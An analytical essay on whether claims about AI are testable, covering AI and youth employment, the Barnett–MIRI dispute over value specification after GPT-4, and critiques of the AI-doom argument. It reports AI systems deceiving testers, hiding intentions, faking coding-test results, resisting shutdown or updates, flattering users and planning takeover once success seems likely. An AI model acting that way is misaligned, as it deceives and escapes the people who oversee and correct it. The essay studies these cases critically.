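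An accusation of AI-washing can be tested. If AI replaced the workers, the company should have cut jobs that AI can do, kept up its output, and not rehired or outsourced the work within a year or two. If the company was AI-washing, at least one of these should be false.

Even honest layoff counts would leave a lot out. A company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to announce, and the Stanford data show reduced hiring. SIEPR also notes that some firms seem to cut staff to free up cash for investment in AI. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI, though no AI took over their work. Anyone who uses the layoff count as a test would have to say in advance whether it should include such cases.

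### Which side changed its terms

People who warned about unemployment now talk more about missing entry-level hires. The order of events partly supports them. Amodei singled out entry-level jobs in May 2025. That summer, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. *AI and jobs, again*, a blog post, recounts that the first Stanford paper appeared almost immediately afterwards and reported the opposite for young workers. So the focus on beginners was on record before the broader measure failed to show AI raising unemployment, and the Stanford paper, which studied millions of payroll records, came out too soon to have been a response.

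Amodei forecast far more than slower hiring, however. He spoke of losing half of entry-level jobs, whereas employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen 11% in three and a half years. Anyone who predicted mass unemployment and now cites the 11% as confirmation has substituted a much weaker claim for the original prediction.

The new measure has since had some success. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly make no predictions, but the gap they first reported could have closed within a year, and instead it widened by four points. The link with automation also held when they used newer data on how people use Claude. This is modest progress in Lakatos's sense, though it gives more support to the claim that young workers in exposed jobs are falling behind than to the claim that AI is responsible.

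The switch from jobs to wages is less impressive. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found slower real wage growth where people use AI most, but no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford economists found nearly the reverse, with a large gap in young people's employment and little difference in base pay. The studies use different data, and both could be right. But someone who counts either result as proof that AI hurts workers has given the claim two ways to be confirmed without saying what would refute it. The problem grows with the number of measures. With twenty independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

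On the other side, "AI isn't affecting jobs" has become "AI isn't affecting jobs overall". The Yale researchers hardly had to change their position, because they never claimed that AI had no effect at all. When they presented their first results at Brookings, they wrote that AI might already be contributing to unemployment among young workers. The Stanford paper was already out by then, so they had seen the evidence their claim needed to account for, and they acknowledged it openly. Commentators who took "no apocalypse" to mean "no effect" did have to change their position.

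The narrower claim also made a prediction, since the occupational mix could have changed while AI improved so quickly. The claim still held a year later. But Gimbel's description of what would change her mind needs more detail. She told Rogelberg that a major effect would appear as massive changes in the mix of jobs and in how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed. She didn't say how large a change counts as "massive". If both changes have to happen, this is an all-of condition, and AI could transform the mix of jobs without meeting it if displaced workers found new jobs quickly.

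### A series, a size and a date

Both sides could now name figures that would settle part of the argument. The thresholds below are suggestions that nobody has yet agreed to.

| Claim | Series and latest value | Supports the claim | Counts against it | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is shrinking entry-level hiring | Stanford's shortfall for ages 22–25: 19% | 25% or more | 15% or less | Data for June 2028 |
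| The damage will spread to experienced workers | Stanford's gap between the most and least exposed groups, ages 35–40: about zero | 10 points or more | Under 5 points | Data for June 2028 |
| AI has no large effect on overall unemployment | Extra rise in unemployment since 2022 in the most exposed fifth, compared with the least: −0.08 points | Under 0.5 points | 1 point or more | End of 2028 |
| Unemployment will reach at least 10% | Official US unemployment rate: 4.2% when Amodei spoke | 10% in any month | Never reaches 10% | May 2030 |

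The shortfall for young workers grew by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would pass 27% by June 2028, so 25% allows for a slight slowdown. Before checking it, the two sides should also agree on how to adjust for education and which government series must move in the same direction. Otherwise, they will still disagree in 2028 about whether ADP's clients are typical.

The second row tests the metaphor in the study's title. Gas in coal mines affected canaries before it affected miners, so if young workers are like canaries, older workers should eventually be affected too. Workers in their late twenties would be a poor test, because people who failed to get a first job at 24 will soon be 28, and the gap will move up with them even if firms treat everyone else as before. Workers aged 35 to 40 in 2028 would be a better test, because they were at least 29 when ChatGPT came out and most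 had started their careers by then.

The closest available measure of Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs is the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in occupations exposed to AI. If that number kept falling at its average pace since November 2022, the decline would reach about 23% by May 2030. Amodei's claim requires a much faster decline, so he could say now how far the number should have fallen by, for instance, the middle of 2028.

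Some people who disagree with Amodei have chosen conditions that take even longer to check. The labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as something on the scale of 2009–13 or worse, but for longer. Annual unemployment in those years ranged from 7.4% to 9.6%. The definition is clear, but even if such a slump began tomorrow, nobody could show he was wrong until about 2032. Amodei could also be right about 10% unemployment without Berger being wrong, if the rate came down within a couple of years.

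A recession could make the last row misleading. Gimbel expects the next recession to be the big test of AI's effect on the labour market, because companies short of money would have more reason to automate. But recessions also destroy jobs that AI can't do. If unemployment reached 10% while builders were losing their jobs faster than accountants and programmers, the figure would match Amodei's prediction, but AI would not be the reason.

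## Did GPT-4 refute an argument about human values?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Almost everyone in the dispute that followed agreed on this. Some readers of MIRI's older essays thought it refuted the essays, and MIRI's researchers replied that those readers had misunderstood them. That reply could be an honest correction or an attempt to avoid refutation by changing definitions, but anyone can check it against the essays, which are public.

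### The burning building and the cauldron

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets the outcome its user wants. The user gives each outcome o a reset probability r(o), and the new probability of o is proportional to

P(o) × (1 − r(o))

If a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset when it lands heads and a 1% chance when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

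Suppose a fire has trapped your mother in a building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so you give it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also care whether she is burned or terrified, and whether anyone else dies saving her. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

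He returned to the problem in a talk at Stanford. Its abstract, Yudkowsky (2016), in *The AI Alignment Problem*, asks whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry safely onto a plate. In the talk, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* transcribes, he gave a robot this goal:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is empty

People also care whether the workshop floods or somebody dies, but U leaves that out. Under U, the robot also never has a reason to stop, since adding more water always makes a full cauldron slightly more certain.

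Seven years before GPT-4, Yudkowsky had also described an AI that handled moral problems well and was still dangerous. The AI is built to produce smiles, and at first it makes people happy. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then thinks of making brains produce their own opiates, realises that "this is not what the programmers want", and hides its intentions so that they won't change its goal. Meanwhile the programmers may be delighted, because "the AGI seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right".

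### Understanding, specifying and caring

Much of the later confusion came from running four things together.

| | Meaning | In the burning building |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The AI can predict what people would approve of | It knows you want your mother alive |
| Specification | People have a function they can use to score any outcome | You can get a reliable score for each way of getting her out |
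| Caring | The AI chooses its actions to bring about what people value | It tries to get her out alive |
| Idealised values | The target is what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which may differ from what they say when asked | The score also covers questions you have never settled, such as whether a frozen head is a person |

An AI can understand human values without giving people a specification of them, because it might lie or stay silent. People can also have a specification that the AI doesn't care about. Even an AI that cares about what people say they want may not serve their idealised values. Yudkowsky proposed idealised values as the target for a superintelligence and called them coherent extrapolated volition.

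### Barnett's case

In October 2023, seven months after conceding his bet on AI milestones, Matthew Barnett set out the case against MIRI. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, reasoned as follows:

1. MIRI never said that advanced AI would fail to understand human values, and always thought that making it care was a further difficulty.
2. MIRI also said that specification was hard, and gave the complexity of human values as a reason.
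3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it gives its judgements openly when asked.
4. People will therefore soon be able to ask a similar model to score outcomes, and use its answers as the missing function.
5. So specification is easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should think alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, somewhat easier too.

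He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that alignment as a whole is easy.

The second step depends on what MIRI wrote, and Barnett had good evidence for it. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he said the critical work was "mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in connecting the AI's search for actions to the resulting goal. Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations, said building a nice AI would be hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

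Barnett also argued that ordinary human judgement was the standard MIRI had set. The 2007 essay says that a finite description would cover "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like one person's judgements rather than an ideal philosopher's conclusions.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting something so complicated into its preferences. He wrote that better prediction helps with that only as much as smoother ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was refuting a view Barnett had explicitly disowned. Barnett was right, although he added his clearest explanation of the difference between understanding and specification only after the first replies. A year later, he admitted that his careless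 wording had made the misreading predictable.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why caring might be harder to produce than understanding. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but not when it has the wrong preferences. For example, developers might want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe when it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it behaves exactly as they hope, and training has nothing to correct. A commenter replied that developers can reward good behaviour as directly as accurate predictions, with as many examples as they like. That should remove bad preferences that show up during training, but the preference in Bensinger's example doesn't show up then.

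Soares thought Barnett had misjudged what makes specification hard. The hard part, he argued, is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning goals that stay good even when something far more capable than a person pursues them. A model may know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and still be unable to do this. Ordinary people can't do it directly either, so matching their judgement isn't enough.

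Barnett found this hard to reconcile with the old examples. He asked why MIRI had used a broom that floods a room to illustrate the problem of finding a goal fit for a superintelligence. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky would rather enhance human intelligence than build AI from scratch, even though enhanced humans wouldn't have superhuman moral judgement. Another reader suspected a motte-and-bailey, with a bold claim about everyday requests and a safer one about superintelligence. Someone answered that the everyday example gets worse as the AI gets more capable, because the AI could leave your mother in the fire and fake a phone call from her to keep you happy. That is a good defence of the argument, but the 2007 essay doesn't include a faked call. In the essay, the pump fails because its user gave it the wrong goal, which is the problem Barnett was writing about.

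### Can a model's judgement become a goal?

In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note at the top of his essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, and that its example wasn't an AI. Barnett replied there that a reliable scoring function would make the problem easier, because an AI would only have to care about that one function, which programmers could connect to it directly.

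Yudkowsky answered that a function has to exist physically, for instance as a person pressing a button. An AI with the goal of getting the button pressed might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought supervisors could stay in control, since it is usually easier to judge an action than to come up with one. In an online note, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he had made the same argument about AI slightly smarter than people, while granting that GPT-4's good behaviour doesn't by itself show that smarter systems will be easy to align.

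Some of this disagreement can be put into numbers. Suppose it takes N bits to describe human values, developers can fix k bits of what an AI wants, and the rest are random. The chance that the AI ends up with human values is then

1 / 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ

If human values take N = 1,000 bits to describe and we have k = 30 bits of control over an AI's goal, there is practically no chance of giving the AI those values. Barnett in effect proposed a much shorter description, "whatever this model approves of", because the model already contains the detail. If that took 25 bits, 30 bits of control would be enough. Yudkowsky answered that k is close to zero, because nobody knows how to give an AI any chosen goal. But then, as a commenter pointed out, the argument depends little on complexity. With no control at all, an AI would end up with even a 25-bit goal only about once in 33 million tries.

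A short description can also specify the wrong goal. One reply to Barnett observed that "Ring a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is short too. A language model is a better adviser than a stranger on the phone because it can check far more decisions and take in more of the context. But an AI whose goal is to get the model's approval has a reason to exploit the model's mistakes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the example of an AI that reads about a harmful text to which the model wrongly gives a high score. If the AI's only goal is a high score, it will produce the text. Barnett had said that his plan also needed a way to make the AI adopt the intended goal, and Kokotajlo replied that this sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

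### What changed and what didn't

| Claim | In the older texts | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would understand human values | Clear in the 2016 talk | Neither side disputes it |
| Making an AI care is a separate problem | Clear in the 2016 talk and in an essay Bensinger wrote in 2013 | Good answers to moral questions barely test it |
| Specifying human values is hard | Clear in Soares's work and on Arbital | Easier than they suggested, at the level of ordinary human judgement |
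| Ordinary human judgement is too low a standard | Ambiguous | Untested |
| AI would master language only shortly before superintelligence | Suggested by a remark Yudkowsky praised in 2010 | Bensinger conceded that language came earlier than they had expected |
| A human-level scoring function was never an important part of the problem | Not stated | Bensinger said so in 2023 |

MIRI distinguished between understanding and caring years before GPT-4, so it did not invent the distinction to defend its argument against evidence from GPT-4. The abstract of Soares's 2016 paper warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

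The standard for specification is harder to judge. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the boundaries of "good" "can't be fully delineated in any training data", which supports Soares's demand for more than ordinary judgement. But according to Arbital, if an AI is built for a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, describing that task safely might be simpler than describing all of human value, though still difficult. GPT-4 is relevant to that more modest problem even if it contains no information about idealised values.

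The last row comes closest to a retreat. Barnett answered Bensinger by citing another Arbital page, according to which a function that outputs true human value "probably solves the whole problem". The page shows that specification once had a central place. It doesn't show that MIRI would have been satisfied with an average person's values, because its standard is true human value "in all its glory". Soares replied that by "value learning" he had always meant getting an AI to act on human values. That fits his 2016 abstract better than his 2017 talk, where he listed connecting the AI to its goal as a separate task. Specification carried less weight in the replies than in the older texts, and nobody at MIRI said plainly that this had changed.

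MIRI could have conceded the point and only slightly lowered its estimate of the total risk. Alignment fails if either specification or caring fails. Suppose someone thinks specification has a 40% chance of failing and caring a 90% chance, independently. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 94%. If GPT-4 had removed the specification risk entirely, the total would fall only to 90%. For someone who gives caring a 30% chance of failing, the same evidence would cut the total from 58% to 30%. The concession Barnett asked for would therefore change a pessimist's estimate much less than an optimist's.

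Yudkowsky said that the prospect that language models might play a central role had made him slightly more hopeful, but that the rise of deep learning had made him much more pessimistic, because nobody can see how such systems reach their decisions.

A reader who later reviewed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* described the change better than either side did. The reviewer wrote that in 2007, people in this community thought only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and by then it would be too late. By 2023, a fairly safe model could do so approximately. The reviewer accepts that understanding was never the problem and explains why it matters that understanding came early.

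Barnett changed his claim too. At the end of 2024 he argued that people around 2015 had expected AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users intend. He acknowledged that this was not identical to the claim in the original post. The new claim is easier to test, but it depends on how models behave, not only on whether people can use the models' judgements.

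### Evidence about caring

Joe Carlsmith took up that evidence in his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith observed that AI systems learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness from human writing early in training. A system could have these concepts without being motivated by them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motivations. He also thought that fairly basic training had produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

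The same models sometimes deceive people, resist being shut down or try to copy themselves elsewhere. Carlsmith wrote that in most of these cases they were pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He had yet to see a worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He complained that people who worry about alignment often count the bad cases as evidence and ignore the good ones. Both are evidence about whether models care about human values, while GPT-4's answers to moral questions were hardly any evidence of that. A model that can explain why deception is wrong but still deceives its user is a small example of knowing without caring, and a model that stays honest in an unfamiliar situation is a small counterexample.

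Carlsmith also questioned how much depends on getting human values exactly right. He accepted that a very powerful AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he argued that developers could aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and that such an AI could have quite inaccurate values without causing a catastrophe. If he is right, the 2007 argument still holds for an AI left to run the world, but is much weaker for the AI that developers should try to build first. He still considered it extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AI smarter than people.

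Neither side named a result that would settle the dispute. Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, but Soares could accept that prediction and keep his view. When Barnett asked what models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028, Soares proposed training one only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. But he said this test was only tangentially related to the relevant ability, so success would prove little. A commenter who sided with MIRI, however, said he would update his view if developers made language models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

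In a closer test, developers could train AI agents harder and harder to earn high scores from a language model, while careful people with time to investigate rated a sample of the results. Both sets of ratings should rise together if the model's judgement is a good enough specification, but if Soares is right, the human ratings should eventually fall while the model's scores keep rising. Barnett and Soares could agree beforehand on how large a gap would support Soares. The test would work only for agents whose results people can still check.

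## Is the case for AI doom unfalsifiable?

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a single superintelligence that left humanity alive would refute it. But if the title is true, nobody would survive the test. Critics have therefore asked what the book's argument predicts about weaker AI systems that people can study safely.

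Companies train AI by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a neural network's parameters so that it produces more of the outputs they reward. They don't write its motives directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end up with a tangle of preferences that nobody chose. These would lead to good behaviour under ordinary conditions, but to something else once the AI has more options. The two compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, but people then invented birth control. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue its strange preferences, and everyone would die as a side effect.

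Yudkowsky and Soares say the main difficulty is the gap between before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and after, when it could do both. Whatever makes the AI safe must already work by then. In a passage from their online supplement, quoted by a commenter under Barak (2025), *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they imagine testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be a good dictator by making him mock dictator of his town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over, but they would have to rely on an untested theory of the AI's mind to know whether the trick was realistic.

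### Core and belt

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of this view is that training doesn't give an AI the goals its makers intend, that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone, and that nobody would get a second try. The protective belt consists of assumptions that reconcile this core with today's mostly helpful chatbots. One is that their friendliness is a kind of performance produced by training. Another is that present systems don't try to take over because they couldn't succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from present models may not carry over to superintelligence, for instance because AIs may start to redesign themselves (*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

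They use the belt when evidence seems to favour the optimists. Another page, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, answers one such finding with the argument that language models switch easily between personas. On this view, good behaviour in one persona, or "mask", reveals little about the machinery that picks the mask, which is what matters. In *Resources for Part II*, they say the book's story of how AI might cause extinction is not a prediction, much as Citrini said of its memo, so events that depart from the story don't count against them.

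Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of chatbots that encourage users' delusions shows how a theory can be protected from contrary evidence. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, they emphasise that the problem has persisted despite companies' efforts to fix it. But according to S.K., a LessWrong user, Yudkowsky has also said there is a decent chance that companies will eventually control it with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". The problem's persistence therefore supports their theory, while its disappearance may only mean that companies have hidden it. They may well be right, but fixing the problem would do little to change their minds.

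### Mechanize's complaint

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and would lose business if governments acted on the book. However, Barnett was making similar objections in 2023, before the company existed.

They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an example of a murderous superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. They call a theory of deep learning that applies only to superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support but discount good behaviour because developers trained for it. They also complain that the pair failed to predict how easy it would be to make language models friendly, then said their theories had been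 compatible with this all along. MIRI's record on that last point is mixed, as its response to GPT-4 showed.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the complaint with a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The co-worker could be plotting to poison everyone, and many possible motives for sharing food are ungenerous, but nobody takes the idea of a plot seriously without specific evidence.

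The comparison is weaker than it looks because people have long experience of co-workers, very few of whom turn out to be poisoners, but not of chatbots. Companies also train chatbots to act friendly, while nobody has trained the co-worker in the same way to bake cookies. But the cookie example does show a gap in the book's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible goals compatible with friendly role-play would lead to disaster if an AI pursued them hard enough. This doesn't show which goals training tends to produce, just as counting possible motives for baking doesn't show how often people poison their colleagues.

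### Six cases of misbehaviour

The supplement lists six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares say look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human.

| What happened | A human parallel | A difficulty for the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware | People scheme when they feel threatened | Testers had used prompts that invited this kind of reasoning, so the drive behind it is unclear |
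| In an invented scenario, nine of ten models were willing to kill a person to avoid an update | People kill to save their own lives | It isn't obvious that an update resembles death |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its results on coding tests, apologised when caught and did it again | Students cheat too | Rewarding a model for passing tests could produce this without any human motive |
| Grok called itself "MechaHitler" | Hitler was a person | Its instructions reportedly told it only not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and few people would react like that |
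| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | People flatter to win approval | Rewarding a model for users' approval could produce this too |
| Chatbots fed users' delusions, though they call this harmful when asked | Cult leaders exploit vulnerable people | Most people who knew that they were causing a psychotic episode would stop |

The two sides are comparing different pairs of theories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory that AIs have alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. The six cases are evidence against the second theory, because developers wanted none of them. Barnett and colleagues compare alien drives with human ones. Each case is about equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But they go too far when they conclude that the cases support the theory of human drives, since what developers rewarded may explain the cheating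 and flattery without either theory.

Barnett and colleagues add that such behaviour is rare. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that human drives led many Germans to support the Nazis, and that a single enhanced person would still need other people's cooperation to take over the world.

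Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that alien drives might not be fatal, so knowing whether an AI's drives are human or alien would not settle the question of doom.

### Separating alien drives from human ones

The supplement has a second, less prominent list that includes better evidence of strangeness. Conversations between language models can turn into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models judged delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players of the video game *Minecraft* into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals and the "spiritual bliss" that some Claude models fell into when they talked to each other. Imitating people doesn't obviously explain any of this. But the supplement's list also includes chatbots that described hunger pangs or a holiday with an ex-wife, as one would expect from a system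 that imitates human writing.

To show that a model has a drive towards spirals and not just an odd habit, researchers could offer it tasks where it must give up some reward to bring spirals into the conversation, and check whether it does so in many settings without a hint from the user. To test the human-drives theory, they could remove stories of blackmail and self-preservation from a model's training data. If the model learned its scheming from people, it should then scheme much less.

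The two sides disagree most directly about prediction. The book describes a mature AI's preferences as "practically impossible to predict". Barnett and colleagues expect an AI's behaviour to be closely and predictably related to its training data. They argue that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They compare training to raising a child, who will very probably come to consider lending at interest immoral if everyone around them does.

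Their argument about control is only partly convincing. Gradient descent can change every parameter, but developers don't know which parameters hold a motive, so they choose data and rewards and then observe how the model behaves. The disagreement concerns present models as much as future ones, so it can be tested now. Before a new model is trained, forecasters who know its data and rewards could write down how it will behave in a hundred unfamiliar situations, including where it will misbehave. If they did much better than people who knew only how earlier models behaved, that would weaken the book's claim about unpredictability, at least for present AI. If they kept missing the important failures, that would weaken the comparison with bringing up children.

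S.K. cites a small piece of evidence of this kind, a comparison of models by the researcher Tim Hua in August 2025, in which Kimi K2 encouraged delusions least often. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own criticism, not on pleasing users. Someone who knew how each company trained its models might have guessed this result. That favours Barnett and colleagues on predictability, but it also suggests that training for approval produced something no developer wanted, as the book would lead one to expect.

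### What good behaviour is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to discount a model's claim to be friendly, because a model trained until it says this will say it whatever its goals are. But if misbehaviour makes a theory more likely, the absence of misbehaviour must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

An annual safety review might have a 30% chance of finding a serious incident if AIs have alien drives and a 10% chance if it is easy to make them nice. An incident would then favour alien drives by 3 to 1, while a clean review would favour niceness by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. It is therefore reasonable to react more strongly to an incident than to a clean review, but ten independent clean reviews would favour niceness by about 12 to 1 (1.286¹⁰).

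The tests must be independent, and a million pleasant conversations with one model are not, since the same training explains them all. Yudkowsky and Soares could also object that developers had trained the model to pass the review, which would make a clean result equally likely under both theories. In that case, they should say beforehand which tests avoid this problem. Otherwise, they can always find a reason to discount a good result after seeing it.

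### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky's general answer to the demand for earlier predictions is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 / 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Similarly, an amateur who plays the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, but can be sure of losing.

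In both examples, however, the confidence comes from earlier tests. Physicists have watched half of a large sample decay in each half-life, and Stockfish has won a great many games. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next week. The endpoint argument explains why Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how doom will happen, but it doesn't justify near certainty about the endpoint when the theory behind it has no similar record.

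A Lawfare review of the book says its thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The endpoint argument leaves out the third question, which is the only one people can answer by watching what happens.

### Testable against whom?

Some of MIRI's defenders argue that a theory is never unfalsifiable on its own, only relative to a rival. Let D be the theory that superintelligence will kill everyone, S the theory that it won't, and E everything that people observe before it arrives. By Bayes' rule,

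P(D | E) / P(S | E) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | S)]

If D and S give the same probability to everything before the end, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An optimist who calls doom untestable then has the same problem, since neither side predicts anything the other doesn't. Compared with people who thought powerful AI was centuries away, the pessimists made a risky prediction that has turned out well. But Barnett also expects powerful AI, so this success gives them no advantage over him.

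Critics object that falsifiability, as Popper defined it, is asymmetrical. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "a black swan exists somewhere". Likewise, no number of safe years strictly refutes "AI will kill everyone one day". A defender can answer that each safe year should still lower the claim's probability a little, and that scientists judge most theories this way anyway.

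That answer works only for people who give probabilities. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a certain kind of incident at 5% and a pessimist puts it at 50%. If the incident doesn't happen, the result favours the optimist by 1.9 to 1 (0.95 / 0.5), and if it does, the result favours the pessimist by 10 to 1 (0.5 / 0.05). A pessimist who says only that the incident "might happen" avoids losing support if it doesn't, but can't fairly claim support if it does. The symmetry argument is right about pairs of precise theories, but the critics are right that a vague theory can escape a test that a precise one would face.

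The symmetry argument is also a problem for the book. If the theories make the same predictions about everything before the end, the six cases of misbehaviour can't be evidence for doom. Yudkowsky and Soares present them as evidence, so they must think the theories already make different predictions about present AI, which means some possible results must count against their own theory.

### The burden of proof

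An untestable claim may still be true. Nobody will ever find out whether the last *Tyrannosaurus* died in the morning, but this is no reason to think that it died in the afternoon. If a claim can't be tested, people shouldn't be very confident that it is true or that it is false.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2017) coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for a misuse of Popper's idea that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. A vulgopopperian knows a little Popper and assumes a similar asymmetry in any dispute, so that the other side has to prove its case while their own view stands by default. Häggström's example was a seminar in Gothenburg by Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who thought superintelligence too remote to worry about and treated the arguments that people could build it by 2100 as showing a "mere logical possibility".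 He thought it would be just as arbitrary to insist that superintelligence is coming unless someone proves that an insurmountable obstacle exists.

Dubhashi compared the danger to the risk that CERN's particle accelerator would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Häggström pointed out that physicists had published strong arguments that such a disaster was very improbable, and said he knew of no comparable arguments for AI.

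Barnett and colleagues come close to vulgopopperianism when they call hidden malice implausible because there is no specific evidence for it. But they also give reasons to expect AI to be controllable, including the argument about gradient descent, so the label doesn't fit the whole essay. People who treat doom as certain until someone proves AI safe make the same mistake in reverse. They may still be right to demand that proof before a company builds superintelligence. Regulators don't let an airline fly a new aircraft just because nobody has shown that it will crash. Someone can accept this rule about who should bear a risk and still think the aircraft is probably safe.

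### What would refute the optimists?

Barnett and colleagues expect iteration to keep AI safe, as it did with cars and planes. Companies release a version, observe its faults and fix them in the next. They deny that there will be a sharp line between AI that can't conquer the world and AI that can. They point out that Microsoft is hard to control but can't conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage. They also observe that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment.

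They don't say what would prove them wrong. When a model behaves well, they take it to show that iteration has worked, and when it misbehaves, they say it has revealed a fault for iteration to fix. This is very similar to what they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a prediction that is easier to refute. He expects AI to advance through many generations of models, each doing longer and more important jobs. If alignment is failing, Barak predicts, people will see many increasingly serious failures well before one that could kill everyone. He thinks it very unlikely that a model would seem perfectly helpful for generations while waiting for a later one to seize power. He admits that people might ignore the warnings, but in that case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". A disaster without earlier warnings would therefore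 count against his view.

Commenters objected to this prediction in two ways. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but expected it to be fast, and pointed out that safety tests catch only some kinds of misalignment. Models could do better on the tests every year while becoming worse in ways that nobody measures. Another commenter showed how steady progress can produce a sudden change. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it looks safe. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it will act on day 18, when they still have a good chance of stopping it. But the developers don't know the threshold, and they may not know how to fix the problems they find.

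Optimists could adopt an any-of condition that doesn't require a catastrophe. They might agree that iteration is failing if the same dangerous behaviour returned in three successive model generations after developers had tried to remove it, or if a widely used model turned out to have pursued a hidden goal for months without any check catching it. Either result would undermine the claim that developers notice problems in time to fix them, though it wouldn't show that doom is likely.

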